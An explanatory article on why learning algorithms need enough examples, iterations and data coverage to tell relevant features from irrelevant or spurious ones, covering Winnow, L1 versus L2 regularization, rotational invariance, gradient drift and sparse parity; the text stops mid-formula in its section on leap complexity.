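# Why learning algorithms need enough training to tell relevant features from irrelevant ones

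## What features, iterations and coverage are

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from data instead of following one written by a programmer. The program starts with a model, a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a learning algorithm changes those numbers until the model's outputs fit the data. At first, the algorithm has no information about which parts of the input are relevant to the answer. For instance, a patient's record may include blood pressure, age and a social security number. *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) points out that an algorithm looking for the smallest set of inputs that fits every diagnosis will pick the social security number, because no two patients share one. That rule fits the training records perfectly but is useless for new patients.

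When a learner has learned to rely on the wrong input, the usual advice is to train it more. "More training" can mean several things, which a toy task is enough to distinguish.

### Two levers and a lamp

An agent (a program that chooses actions) faces a left lever and a right lever. On each trial, it pulls one of them and gets either a coin or nothing. The right lever gives a coin more often. A lamp above the levers lights at random on about half the trials.

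A feature is any property of the input that a learner can use. Some features are given directly, like a pixel or a sensor reading, and others are computed by the model, such as "the lamp has been on twice in a row". In the lever task, the side of a lever is a core feature, or relevant feature, because it determines which pull is better. The lamp is an irrelevant feature because the odds are the same whether it is on or off. Over six or seven trials, the lamp may still happen to be on for every winning pull, and an agent that stopped learning then could choose levers based on the lamp.

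In a modified version of the apparatus, a switch in plain view sets which lever pays on each trial, and it is set to "right" more often than "left". The lamp no longer lights at random, but is usually on when the right lever pays and off when the left one does. An agent that ignores the switch and follows the lamp will collect nearly every coin. The switch is the core feature. The lamp is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the correct answer in the training data but doesn't determine it. If someone rewires the lamp, the agent that follows it starts losing.

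A disagreeing case is a trial on which the switch and the lamp point to different levers. The agreement rate, q, is the share of trials on which they agree, so 1 − q is the share of disagreeing cases. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, built the same arrangement into an artificial dataset. Each input is a string of plus and minus ones. One group of positions feeds a core function, which determines the label (the correct answer for that example). A separate group feeds a spurious function, and the remaining positions are noise. The two functions agree on an example with probability λ, so λ is the agreement rate, q. At λ = 0.5, the spurious function is unrelated to the label.

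### Strong and weak relevance

"Relevant" had several incompatible definitions in the machine learning literature when John and colleagues took it up, and they replaced them with two grades. Write Y for the label, Xᵢ for the feature in question and Sᵢ for all the other features together. Xᵢ is strongly relevant if, for some combination of values that can occur,

p(Y | Xᵢ, Sᵢ) ≠ p(Y | Sᵢ).

A feature Xᵢ is strongly relevant if knowing it changes the probability of some answer even when all the other features are known. It is weakly relevant if it isn't strongly relevant but knowing it changes the probability of some answer when only some smaller set of the other features is known. A feature that is neither is irrelevant. Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, restated this in terms of an ideal classifier that uses the true probabilities. Removing a strongly relevant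 feature always makes that classifier worse, while removing a weakly relevant one does so only if certain other features are also removed.

Their example has five true-or-false features. X₄ is always the opposite of X₂, and X₅ is always the opposite of X₃. The label is true when exactly one of X₁ and X₂ is true. X₁ is therefore strongly relevant, X₂ and X₄ are weakly relevant because either can replace the other, and X₃ and X₅ are irrelevant. None of the five features changes the odds of the label on its own, so a learner that checks them one at a time would find no relevant features, even though X₁ is indispensable.

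In the version of the lever task with the switch, the lamp is only weakly relevant under the 1994 definitions, because it helps someone who cannot see the switch but adds nothing for someone who can. The switch is strongly relevant as long as the two sometimes disagree. If they never disagree in the data, each can replace the other, so both are weakly relevant and no one can tell from those data which of them moves the coins. The 1994 definitions are about prediction under a given distribution of cases, whereas "core" and "spurious" also concern what happens when the distribution changes.

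John and colleagues used decision trees to show how practical learners do worse than the ideal classifier. A decision tree classifies a case by testing one feature after another, and the standard programs build it greedily, choosing at each point the single feature that best separates the cases at hand. In their example, the label is true when A0 and A1 are both true, or when B0 and B1 are both true. They added a random feature and another that matches the label 75% of the time. A0, A1, B0 and B1 each match the label in only 11 of the 16 possible combinations of those four features, about 69%. The merely correlated feature therefore looks best, and the programs ID3, C4.5 and CART all put it at the root of the tree.

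In Kohavi and John's example, the mistaken first test splits the 32 training cases between two branches, and neither has enough cases to show the true rule. The program then tests the random feature as well. C4.5 made errors on 18.8% of test cases, but the error fell to zero after a search procedure discarded unhelpful features. With a much larger training set, the mistaken first test would probably have mattered little, since each branch would still have had enough cases to recover the rule. Purely irrelevant features can also increase error. On the Monk1 benchmark, with 124 training cases, C4.5 had an error rate of 24.3% with three irrelevant features present and 11.1% without them.

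### Gradient steps and the loop of reinforcement learning

Neural networks, the models behind most current AI systems, learn by gradient steps. Suppose a small model codes "right" and "on" as +1 and "left" and "off" as −1, computes a × switch + b × lamp, and converts the sum into a probability that the right lever pays. The loss is a number that measures how far a prediction is from the label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer, which comes to 0.51 for a probability of 0.6 and 0.11 for a probability of 0.9. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter: how fast the loss would rise if a went up slightly, and likewise for b. A gradient step moves every parameter a short way against its slope,

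new a = a − η × (slope of the loss in a),

where η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. One such update of all the parameters is an iteration. An iteration usually averages the loss over a batch of examples, and a complete pass through the training set is an epoch. In the illustration in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, 1,000 examples in batches of 50 make 20 iterations per epoch.

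Learning from labels in this way is called supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the right answer, and the agent has to work out which actions are good from the rewards that follow them. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, describes this process. At each time step the agent receives a description of its situation and selects an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and a description of the new situation. It aims to maximize the sum of rewards over time. Sutton and Barto call the description the state and assume for most purposes that it includes everything about the past that matters for the future. In practice, the description an agent receives may omit some of this information and include plenty that is irrelevant, and it is usually called an observation. The agent's policy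 is the rule it uses to choose actions based on observations. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, such as a game of chess or a trip through a maze. In the lever task, the observation is the switch and the lamp, the action is a pull, the reward is one coin or none, and each pull is an episode. The agent learns only what the chosen lever paid, which is one reason learning from reward takes more trials than learning from labels.

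### Examples, iterations and coverage

Here, each fresh trial counts as an example, even if it looks the same as an earlier one. Sample complexity is the number of examples or episodes a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. An iteration is one change to the parameters, whether it uses a fresh trial or an old one. Coverage is how much of the possible situations and combinations of features the training data contains. The lever task with the switch has four combinations (switch left or right, lamp on or off), so its coverage is easy to count. The table assumes one gradient step per trial unless otherwise noted.

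| Training run | Fresh trials | Iterations | Combinations seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten recorded trials, a thousand passes | 10 | 10,000 | often 2 of 4 |
| A million episodes in which switch and lamp never disagree | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2 of 4 |
| A million varied trials, averaged into a single update | 1,000,000 | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| One trial of each combination, a thousand passes | 4 | 4,000 | 4 of 4 |

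When two features agree in 95% of trials, a set of ten trials has about a 60% chance of containing no case where they disagree, and training on that set a thousand times will not add one. The million episodes have the same problem, because an agent that follows the lamp would earn exactly the same reward in all of them as an agent that follows the switch. With the single update on a million varied trials, the data are sufficient to tell the features apart, but the parameters have barely changed. Four trials with full coverage are enough when the switch always decides the outcome, but they are far too few in the original task, where the right lever only pays out more often and one coin is weak evidence.

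Extra iterations can stand in for extra examples, but only up to a limit. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves that in linear regression, the fitting of a weighted sum, the first few passes over a dataset are worth nearly as much as the same quantity of fresh data. The benefit then levels off, at a higher level for larger datasets. For language models, *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) adopts an earlier formula by Muennighoff and colleagues with a similar shape. With U distinct tokens (words or pieces of words), the usable signal never exceeds (1 + R) × U, however often training repeats them, where R is a constant that describes how quickly repetition loses its value.

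*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that repeated text keeps helping in one respect but also causes overfitting, in which the model learns accidental features of the sample. The harm from overfitting grows more than proportionally with repetition, and most steeply for large models on small datasets. But *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, with the same amount of compute, more passes over fewer examples could beat more distinct examples. Those models had already been through general training and were learning from long written-out reasoning, which may explain why they could learn so much from so few examples. There is therefore no fixed rate at which extra iterations can replace examples.

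Coverage varies separately from features and iterations. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained very small language models on 100 artificial facts, each a pair of symbols, placed in ten kinds of surrounding text called templates. They varied the number of templates each fact appeared in from one to nine, and always trained for 30,000 iterations. All the models eventually recalled the facts perfectly in the templates where they had seen them. Some models trained with very low diversity failed when a familiar fact appeared in a template where they had not seen it. For certain kinds of template, the researchers concluded that "no amount of additional training" would fix this, though they observed only that performance stayed flat until training ended. Wider coverage also needed more iterations to show a benefit, since models with more varied data learned the facts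 more slowly at first and overtook the others only later.

Counting examples can also understate coverage. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, studied a method in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model supplies its own probabilities for every next token. The student therefore learns from every partial answer it passes through, and one question can produce a great many. They sorted the partial answers from training on a full set of about 17,000 mathematics questions into 200 clusters, then counted how many clusters smaller sets of questions reached. A single question reached 71.5% of them, mostly within 100 steps, and 16 varied questions reached 98.9% and matched the accuracy of full training. These percentages are relative to what full training visits, which is narrower than everything the student might meet later.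 The student still needed hundreds of steps to absorb even a fixed set of partial answers, so in this setting iterations limited learning more than examples or coverage did.

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) gives a reason why variety can matter more than volume. If the possible cases are divided into blocks that matter for the task, repeating an identical question and answer adds no information, while a question from a block missing from the data can add a good deal. In the lever task with the switch, the missing blocks are usually the disagreeing cases. However, the argument concerns only what the data contains, and a model that learns in small gradient steps may still need many passes to learn it.

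An agent that keeps following the lamp after someone has rewired it may have had too few trials, too few updates, or no trial on which the lamp and the switch disagreed. Its behaviour looks the same in all three cases, but the remedy depends on which of the three was lacking.

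## How many examples it takes to rule out chance correlations

After only a few examples, an irrelevant feature may have matched every answer by luck. This is unlikely for any particular feature, but a learner usually has many to choose from, and the more there are, the more likely it is that at least one fits. In principle, a small number of examples is enough to rule out such matches, but many common learning algorithms need far more.

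### Counting impostors

Suppose that every example has one core feature, which always equals the label, and d irrelevant features, each of which is true or false with equal probability and independently of everything else. A given irrelevant feature matches the first label with probability 1/2, the first two with probability 1/4, and all n labels with probability 2⁻ⁿ. A feature that matches all of them is an impostor, because nothing in the data distinguishes it from the core feature. Each of the d features has the same chance, so the expected number of impostors is

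d × 2⁻ⁿ.

Suppose there are 1,000 irrelevant features, and each independently has a 1/2 chance of matching the label on any given example. With 10 examples, the expected number of features that match the label every time is 1,000/1,024, or about one, and the chance of at least one is about 62%. With 20 examples, the expected number falls to about 0.001.

The probability of at least one impostor can't exceed the expected number. To keep that probability below some small value δ, it is therefore enough that d × 2⁻ⁿ ≤ δ, which rearranges to

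n ≥ log₂(d/δ).

Ruling out chance correlations among 1,000 features with a failure probability of 1% takes 17 examples. For a million features it takes 27, because doubling the number of features adds only one example.

The number d has to include every rule the learner might adopt, not just the original features. If the learner can also use the opposite of each feature, 1,000 features become 2,000 candidates. If it can check whether two features are equal, there are another 499,500 candidates, and the required number of examples rises to 26.

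Noise raises the number further. In the original lever task, where the right lever only pays out more often, even the core feature sometimes fails to match the outcome. Suppose it matches with probability 1/2 + γ. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of many independent trials is likely to stray from its expected value. It shows that about 2 ln(d/δ)/γ² examples are enough for the core feature to match the outcome more often than every irrelevant one. With a core feature that matches 75% of the time, 1,000 irrelevant features and δ = 1%, this is about 370 examples. The number still grows only with the logarithm of d.

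These calculations hold for irrelevant features but not for spurious ones, which can fit many more examples because they usually agree with the core feature.

The logarithmic count also assumes a learner that compares every candidate with the data. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) analyses such a learner, the halving algorithm. It keeps a list of all rules that fit the examples so far and predicts whatever the majority of them predict. Each mistake removes at least half of the list, so starting with 1,000 candidate rules, the algorithm makes at most nine mistakes. But the list quickly becomes unmanageable when the answer depends on several features, because there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 features out of 1,000.

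### Winnow

Littlestone's own algorithm, Winnow, gets a similar result while storing just one number per feature. It learns rules of the form "the answer is yes if at least one of these k features is on", without being given the k features or the value of k. It predicts the answer to each example and is then told whether the prediction was right.

Every feature starts with a weight of 1. Winnow adds up the weights of the features that are on and predicts "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. A good threshold is d/2. If the prediction is right, the weights stay the same. If Winnow predicts "no" and the answer is "yes", it doubles the weight of every feature that was on. If it predicts "yes" and the answer is "no", it sets those weights to zero, since none of those features can be relevant.

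Here is a run with eight features, a threshold of 4, and feature 1 as the only relevant one:

| Trial | Features on | Total weight | Prediction | Answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | no | yes | weights 1, 2 and 3 rise to 2 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 5 | yes | no | weights 2, 3 and 4 fall to 0 |
| 3 | 1, 5 | 3 | no | yes | weight 1 rises to 4, weight 5 to 2 |
| 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 5 | yes | no | weights 5 to 8 fall to 0 |
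| 5 | 1 | 4 | no | yes | weight 1 rises to 8 |

After these five mistakes, only feature 1 has any weight, and that weight is above the threshold, so Winnow will make no more mistakes on this task.

Littlestone proved that the total number of mistakes never exceeds

2k log₂ d + 2,

whatever examples arrive and in whatever order. The proof counts doublings and eliminations separately. An elimination never affects a relevant feature, because it happens only when the answer is "no" and all relevant features are off. Every doubling affects at least one relevant feature. No weight can rise above d, since Winnow only doubles weights when their total is at most d/2. Each relevant weight can therefore double at most log₂ d times, which allows at most k log₂ d doublings altogether.

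The sum of all the weights limits the number of eliminations. It starts at d, each doubling adds at most d/2, and each elimination removes at least d/2. The sum can't go below zero, so eliminations can outnumber doublings by at most two. Adding the limits on doublings and eliminations gives the bound.

Winnow makes at most 61 mistakes when three of 1,000 features are relevant, and at most 121 when three of a million are. No algorithm could do much better, because Littlestone proved that with k relevant features out of d, every algorithm makes at least k⌊log₂(d/k)⌋ mistakes on some rule and sequence of examples. For three relevant features out of 1,000, this lower bound is 24 mistakes.

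The perceptron, an older algorithm, also predicts by comparing a weighted sum with a threshold, but after a mistake it changes the weights by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Littlestone cited experiments by Hampson and Volper in which its mistakes grew in proportion to the number of irrelevant features. Kivinen and colleagues later proved that if the examples are chosen to be as difficult as possible, the perceptron makes a number of mistakes proportional to d. Part of the reason is that adding 1 after each mistake takes more than a thousand mistakes to raise a weight from 1 to 1,024, whereas doubling takes ten.

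A mistake bound limits how many mistakes a learner makes but not when it makes them, so it doesn't determine how many examples the learner needs. The same easy example might come up a thousand times before an informative one does. If the examples are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, standard conversions turn a mistake bound into a number of training examples. This version of Winnow also depends on correct labels. If a "yes" is wrongly recorded as "no", Winnow may set a relevant feature's weight to zero, where it will stay because doubling zero gives zero.

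### L1 and L2 penalties

Logistic regression, a more common method, turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, like the small switch-and-lamp model in the previous section. With few examples and many features, it tends to overfit. The usual remedy is regularization, which adds to the loss a penalty for large weights. An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, |w₁| + … + |w_d|, and an L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of their squares, w₁² + … + w_d².

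Suppose that 100 features happen to be identical in the training data. The model makes the same predictions whether it puts a weight of 1 on one of them or a weight of 0.01 on each. The L1 penalty is also the same, but the L2 penalty is 100 times smaller for the spread-out weights, so L2 pushes the model to use all 100 features a little. L1 doesn't, and in practice it often sets many weights to exactly zero.

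Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved that if a small set of features is enough to predict well, logistic regression with an L1 penalty comes close to the best predictor that uses such a set, with a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of d, the total number of features. The number of examples also depends polynomially on other quantities, including the number of relevant features, the size of their weights and the accuracy required. The procedure sets aside part of the data to choose the strength of the penalty.

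Ng's result for L2 is much less favourable. It covers every rotationally invariant algorithm, including the perceptron, many neural networks, and logistic regression with an L2 penalty or no penalty. For each of these algorithms, there is a problem in which the label depends only on whether one feature is above a threshold, but the algorithm needs a number of examples at least proportional to d/ε to keep its error rate within ε. A good feature-selection method would need only about log d examples for the same problem.

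In the first experiment, Ng trained each model on 100 examples with up to 1,000 features, only one of which was relevant. As the number of features grew, the error stayed low with an L1 penalty but quickly approached 50% with an L2 penalty, which is no better than guessing. L1 also worked better with many irrelevant features when Ng used three relevant features or 200 training examples.

Support vector machines are also rotationally invariant with most of their usual settings, yet they can work well with enormous numbers of features. They look for the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. Ng argued that irrelevant features still hurt them, because their accuracy depends on the margin relative to the overall spread of the data. Irrelevant features don't shrink the margin, but they increase the spread, so the ratio gets worse.

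### Why rotational invariance blocks feature selection

An algorithm is rotationally invariant if rotating all the training inputs and the test input in the same way doesn't change its predictions. In the lever task with the switch, we can plot each trial as a point, with the switch on the horizontal axis and the lamp on the vertical axis. After a 45-degree rotation, each coordinate is a mixture of switch and lamp, so the rule "follow the switch", which used one coordinate, now uses both equally.

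A rotationally invariant algorithm makes the same predictions from either graph. It can't favour rules that use only one coordinate, because its predictions would then change with the rotation. If the weights are drawn as an arrow, the L2 penalty depends only on the arrow's length, so rotation doesn't change it. Rotation can change the L1 penalty, which adds up the sizes of the weights. Weights of 1 and 0 add up to 1, but after a 45-degree rotation they become about 0.71 and 0.71, which add up to about 1.41.

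A learner restricted to rules that use only one of 1,000 features can identify the right feature with about ten yes-or-no answers. A rotationally invariant learner has a much larger search, because it has to find a direction in a 1,000-dimensional space, and specifying a direction takes 999 numbers.

*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) gives a simple example of how rotational invariance prevents learning. Each input is a list of d numbers, all zero except for one that is +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that number. For a given training set, a rotationally invariant algorithm's predictions depend only on the inner products (the sums of the products of matching entries) of the new input with the training inputs. If the new input's non-zero entry is in a position that was always zero in training, all of these inner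 products are zero whether the entry is +1 or −1, so the algorithm can only guess the label. After d/2 examples, at least half of the positions are still new, so the algorithm will get at least a quarter of all cases wrong on average.

In that example every position matters, but the same difficulty arises when only one does. *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid, 2020) uses d inputs made of +1s and −1s, in which the inner product of any two different inputs is zero. The label is one of the features. Always answering zero gives an average squared error of 1. After k training examples, the error of any rotationally invariant algorithm is still at least 1 − k/d, so training on half of the d inputs reduces the error by at most half.

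Preprocessing can introduce the same problem. Principal component analysis replaces the original features with mixtures of them along the directions in which the data varies most. Ng pointed out that any algorithm that starts with this step becomes rotationally invariant, provided the features weren't rescaled first. An L1 penalty applied afterwards would favour rules that use few mixtures, but those rules may still depend on many of the original features.

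### Which neural networks the bound covers

Warmuth and colleagues gave conditions under which a neural network is rotationally invariant. The network's first layer is fully connected, meaning that each of its units computes a weighted sum of all the inputs. The initial weights of that layer are zero or drawn from a distribution with no preferred direction, for example independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero. Gradient descent updates the first layer, and the inputs affect updates to later layers only through the first layer's sums.

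Under these conditions, each gradient step changes the weights of a first-layer unit by some combination of the training inputs. If the inputs rotate, the changes rotate with them and the weighted sums stay the same. Later layers receive only those sums, so adding more or wider layers doesn't help. Li and colleagues showed that momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, doesn't help either, and neither does an L2 penalty or a different learning rate schedule.

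Ng's bound is a worst case, and the difficult problem may differ from one algorithm to another. Li and colleagues therefore built a single task that is hard for every rotationally invariant algorithm: deciding whether the first half of the inputs has a larger sum of squares than the second half. Fully connected networks need a number of examples that grows at least as fast as d², but a suitable convolutional network needs only a constant number. Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights to successive patches of the input, so the arrangement of the inputs is built into their structure. This task has no irrelevant features, so it shows that rotational invariance can increase the number of examples needed in other kinds of problems too.

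The early results are also limited mostly to training sets with fewer examples than features. Without noise, ordinary linear regression needs only d sufficiently varied examples to identify the one relevant feature exactly. But *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues, 2024) proved that the disadvantage persists beyond that point if the labels are noisy. The proof relies on the fact that a rotationally invariant algorithm performs equally well on every rotated version of a problem. Such an algorithm therefore can't do better on the original than the best possible learner does on a randomly rotated version, which hides that a single feature determines the label.

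Randomly sampled labels can also add noise, even when no measurement is faulty. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies labels drawn at random from the true probabilities, so an example with a 70% chance of "yes" is still labeled either "yes" or "no". With n examples, the excess loss of a rotationally invariant algorithm is at least proportional to (d − 1)/n. A simple alternative achieves an excess loss of order k log(d)/n, where k is again the number of relevant features. For five relevant features out of 1,000, d − 1 is 999 and k log d is about 35. If the labels are the probabilities themselves, the rotationally invariant method recovers exactly the right weights when n exceeds d and the inputs are varied enough.

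The alternative is to replace each weight with a product of two parameters, w = u × v, and run gradient descent on u and v. The product then changes at a rate proportional to its current size, so, as in Winnow, weights that have started to grow do so faster and faster, while the others stay near zero. Researchers call this a spindly network. Its advantage depends on stopping training at the right time, because it eventually fits the noise as well.

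In 2024, Warmuth and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. Networks with fully connected and spindly input layers both reached 85% accuracy on the original pictures. When the researchers doubled the number of inputs by adding noise pixels, the network with the spindly layer still reached 85%, but the fully connected one fell to 71%, even after much longer training. The fully connected network gave the noise pixels weights almost as large as those of the picture pixels. The theorems assume inputs with no preferred direction, which isn't true of pictures, so this result suggests that the problem is not confined to artificial data.

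Changing the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates, is a less reliable remedy. The widely used optimizer Adam adapts the step size separately for each parameter, so it isn't rotationally invariant. Ng's lower bound therefore doesn't apply to it, but that doesn't make it good at selecting features. Warmuth and colleagues found that in linear problems, Adam and the related optimizer Adagrad move away from solutions with few relevant features and learn the noise before the signal. Li and colleagues also proved a weaker lower bound for such methods, using a task on which fully connected networks still need a number of examples at least proportional to d.

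Adam's results can also depend on how the data is oriented. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025), in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, used a two-dimensional task in which the ideal boundary between the classes is bent. Adam learned a bent boundary, whereas gradient descent learned a straight one. After they rotated the data by less than six degrees, Adam also learned a straight boundary, which was worse than the one gradient descent found.

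Rotational symmetry can be useful when a problem's structure isn't tied to particular features. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) compared nine optimizers on recovering a 40-by-40 table of numbers from a limited set of measurements. Every row of the table was a mixture of the same three underlying rows, a pattern that doesn't depend on any individual coordinate. The four optimizers with rotational symmetry, including gradient descent and the newer Muon, recovered the table more accurately than the five without it, including Adam. Singh studied rotations inside the model, not rotations of the input features, but the same algebra suggests that a fully connected input layer trained with Muon would still be subject to the linear lower bound.

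The bound also doesn't cover pretrained networks, which learn from other data before they see the task. The proof assumes that the initial weights come from a distribution without a preferred direction, and pretrained weights don't. Falling outside the bound doesn't guarantee that a pretrained network will need only logarithmically many examples. It may need very few if it has already learned to use the features that matter for the new task, but it may need more than a network that starts from random weights if it has learned to use others.

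## How gradient steps separate relevant from irrelevant inputs

Gradient descent changes all the weights slightly at each step, rather than comparing a list of candidate rules with the data. A relevant feature stands out only once its weight has outgrown those of the irrelevant features. If the relevant feature is informative on its own, a short calculation gives the number of steps this takes. Features that are informative only in combination take far longer.

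### Drift against noise

Suppose a model predicts a yes-or-no label from a weighted sum of one relevant feature and d irrelevant ones. Every feature is +1 or −1, all the weights start at zero, and each gradient step uses one fresh example. While the weights are small, a step moves a feature's weight up if the feature matches the example's label, and down by the same amount if it doesn't. An irrelevant feature matches half the time, so its weight goes up about as often as down. If the relevant feature matches 55% of the time, its weight goes up slightly more often than down.

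Let η be the learning rate, ημ the average change in the relevant weight per step, and ησ the standard deviation of a single change. In this example μ/σ is about 0.1, the difference between 55% and 45%.

After t steps, the relevant weight has drifted to about ημt. The changes in an irrelevant weight mostly cancel, so it has wandered only about ησ√t from zero. But there are d irrelevant weights, and the largest of them has probably wandered about ησ√(2t ln d). The drift grows faster than the noise, and the two are equal when μt = σ√(2t ln d), which gives

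t = 2(σ/μ)² ln d.

With μ/σ = 0.1, separating relevant from irrelevant features takes about 1,400 steps when there are 1,000 irrelevant features and about 2,800 when there are a million. Multiplying the number of irrelevant features by a thousand therefore only doubles the number of steps, but halving μ/σ quadruples it. The number of steps doesn't depend on the learning rate, which cancels out.

The table gives values for the case with 1,000 irrelevant features, in units of ησ. The last column is the typical size of the irrelevant features' combined contribution to a prediction.

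| Steps | Relevant weight | Typical irrelevant weight | Largest irrelevant weight | Irrelevant features combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 37 | 316 |
| 1,400 | 140 | 37 | 139 | 1,183 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 71 | 263 | 2,236 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 316 | 1,175 | 10,000 |

After 1,400 steps, the relevant feature can be identified by its weight, which is the largest. But the 1,000 small irrelevant weights together still contribute more to the model's predictions, which agree with the relevant feature only slightly more than half the time. The two contributions become equal after d(σ/μ)² steps, here 100,000. That number is proportional to d, as the lower bound for rotationally invariant algorithms such as this one would suggest.

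The calculation ignores the noise in the relevant weight itself, which is about 37 units after 1,400 steps. Requiring a lead of twice that noise raises the number of steps to about 3,300. The calculation also assumes that the irrelevant features are independent and equally noisy, and that the average push on each weight stays the same throughout training, although with most losses the pushes shrink as the predictions improve. Averaging each step over a batch of B fresh examples divides the number of steps by B, but the total number of examples stays the same.

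### Features that are informative only in combination

In the sparse parity problem, no relevant feature is informative on its own. Each input is a string of d random bits, coded as +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. Flipping any one of those k bits flips the label, but each bit alone matches the label exactly half the time. So does the product of any wrong set of bits, which means a guess that gets all but one of the bits right matches the label no more often than a completely wrong one. With k = 2, this is the "exactly one of the two is true" rule in Kohavi and John's five-feature example.

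There are 19,600 ways to choose three bits out of 50, but by the impostor count, 21 examples are enough to identify the right choice with 99% probability. If all the labels are correct, Gaussian elimination, an algebraic method, can also find the bits quickly. Learners that rely on noisy averages over the data have a much harder time, because they need on the order of dᵏ averages to find k relevant bits among d. Gradient descent works in much the same way, since each step follows an average over examples.

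*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) uses a single unit of a neural network to show that gradient descent still has useful information to learn from. The unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. All its weights start at 1. When the sum is positive, a gradient step changes the weight of bit i in proportion to the label times bit i; otherwise the weights stay the same.

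Multiplying the label by bit i gives a product of k − 1 bits if bit i is relevant, because its square is 1, and a product of k + 1 bits if it is irrelevant. Whether the sum is positive depends on a majority vote among all the bits. For even k, this vote correlates weakly with the product of k − 1 bits and even more weakly with the product of k + 1, so the average gradient is larger for the relevant weights.

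With 101 bits, two of them relevant, the average push is about 0.04 in size for a relevant weight and 0.0004 for an irrelevant one. With four relevant bits, these sizes fall to 0.0004 and 0.00001. For k relevant bits out of d, the gap between the two shrinks in proportion to d^(−(k−1)/2), while the noise in a single step stays about the same. By the drift formula, separating them then takes on the order of d^(k−1) steps, times a logarithm. For 101 bits and one example per step, that is about 2,900 steps with two relevant bits and 29 million with four. This is only a rough guide to real training, partly because the gap tends to grow as training proceeds, as Barak and colleagues observed.

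Ordinary networks learned sparse parities in the experiments, which covered 15 configurations, from a single unit to networks 1,000 units wide. The inputs had 10 to 30 bits, two to four of them relevant, and each batch contained one to 1,024 fresh examples. For every combination, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. The proof for standard two-layer networks covers fewer cases because it requires specially chosen starting weights and batch sizes that grow at least in proportion to dᵏ, where d is the number of bits and k is the number of relevant ones.

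### Progress on a flat loss curve

In most of these runs, the loss and the error rate barely moved for a long time and then suddenly dropped. The curves alone make training look like a random search that eventually happens to find the right bits.

Barak and colleagues found several reasons to reject the random-search explanation. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but they saw no early successes in a million runs. The time to success depended mainly on the starting weights and much less on which examples the network then received. A random search should also be faster in a much wider network, because many units would search at once, but increasing the width beyond a certain point brought no further speed-up.

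Plots of the individual weights showed that the relevant ones grew steadily throughout the plateau. The loss began to fall only once the relevant weights were larger than all the irrelevant ones. In the linear case, the weights also separate well before the predictions improve, but the loss drops much more abruptly in sparse parity.

Barak and colleagues analysed an idealized network that splits the input into k groups with one relevant bit in each, computes a weighted sum for each group, and multiplies the sums. On average, each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights, so growth is slow while they are small and accelerates as they rise. With three groups and all weights starting at 1, the relevant weights are 1/(1 − s) after a share s of the total training time. They reach 2 at the halfway point, 10 after 90% of the time and 100 after 99%.

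If each group has 10,000 bits, the irrelevant bits in a group contribute noise of about 100. The prediction is correct only when none or two of the three sums have the wrong sign. The error rate falls below 49% only when the relevant weights reach about 35, which happens after 97% of the training time, so nearly all of the visible improvement happens in the remaining 3%.

Plateaus are common in sparse parity but not universal. Very wide networks whose units raise their weighted sums to the k-th power improved steadily from the start when trained on large batches. Label noise mostly slows learning. Flipping 49% of the labels at random shrinks the average push to a fiftieth of its size, so the drift formula gives about 2,500 times as many steps. Barak and colleagues found that networks could still learn a parity of three bits out of 50 with this much noise.

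### Staircases and leap complexity

Sparse parity is hard partly because it offers no easier problem to solve first. For numerical labels, compare the product z₁z₂z₃ with the sum

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃,

where the z's are three unknown bits out of d. Both depend on the same bits, but bit 1 has a direct connection with the value of the sum, so its weight drifts upwards as in the simple case. For a unit that already responds to bit 1, the term z₁z₂ makes bit 2 informative. Once the network has learned bits 1 and 2, the last term makes bit 3 informative.

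Functions like this sum are called staircases. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) proves that a two-layer network can learn a function from a number of fresh examples proportional to d only if the function's terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit to those already covered. This condition is also sufficient, apart from a vanishingly small set of exceptions. The staircase above meets this condition, but z₁z₂z₃ alone does not.

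Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, turned this condition into a scale. For each possible order of the terms, take the largest number of new bits that any term adds. The leap complexity, L, is the smallest value this can have over all orders. They conjectured that a network needs about

d^max(L−1, 1)

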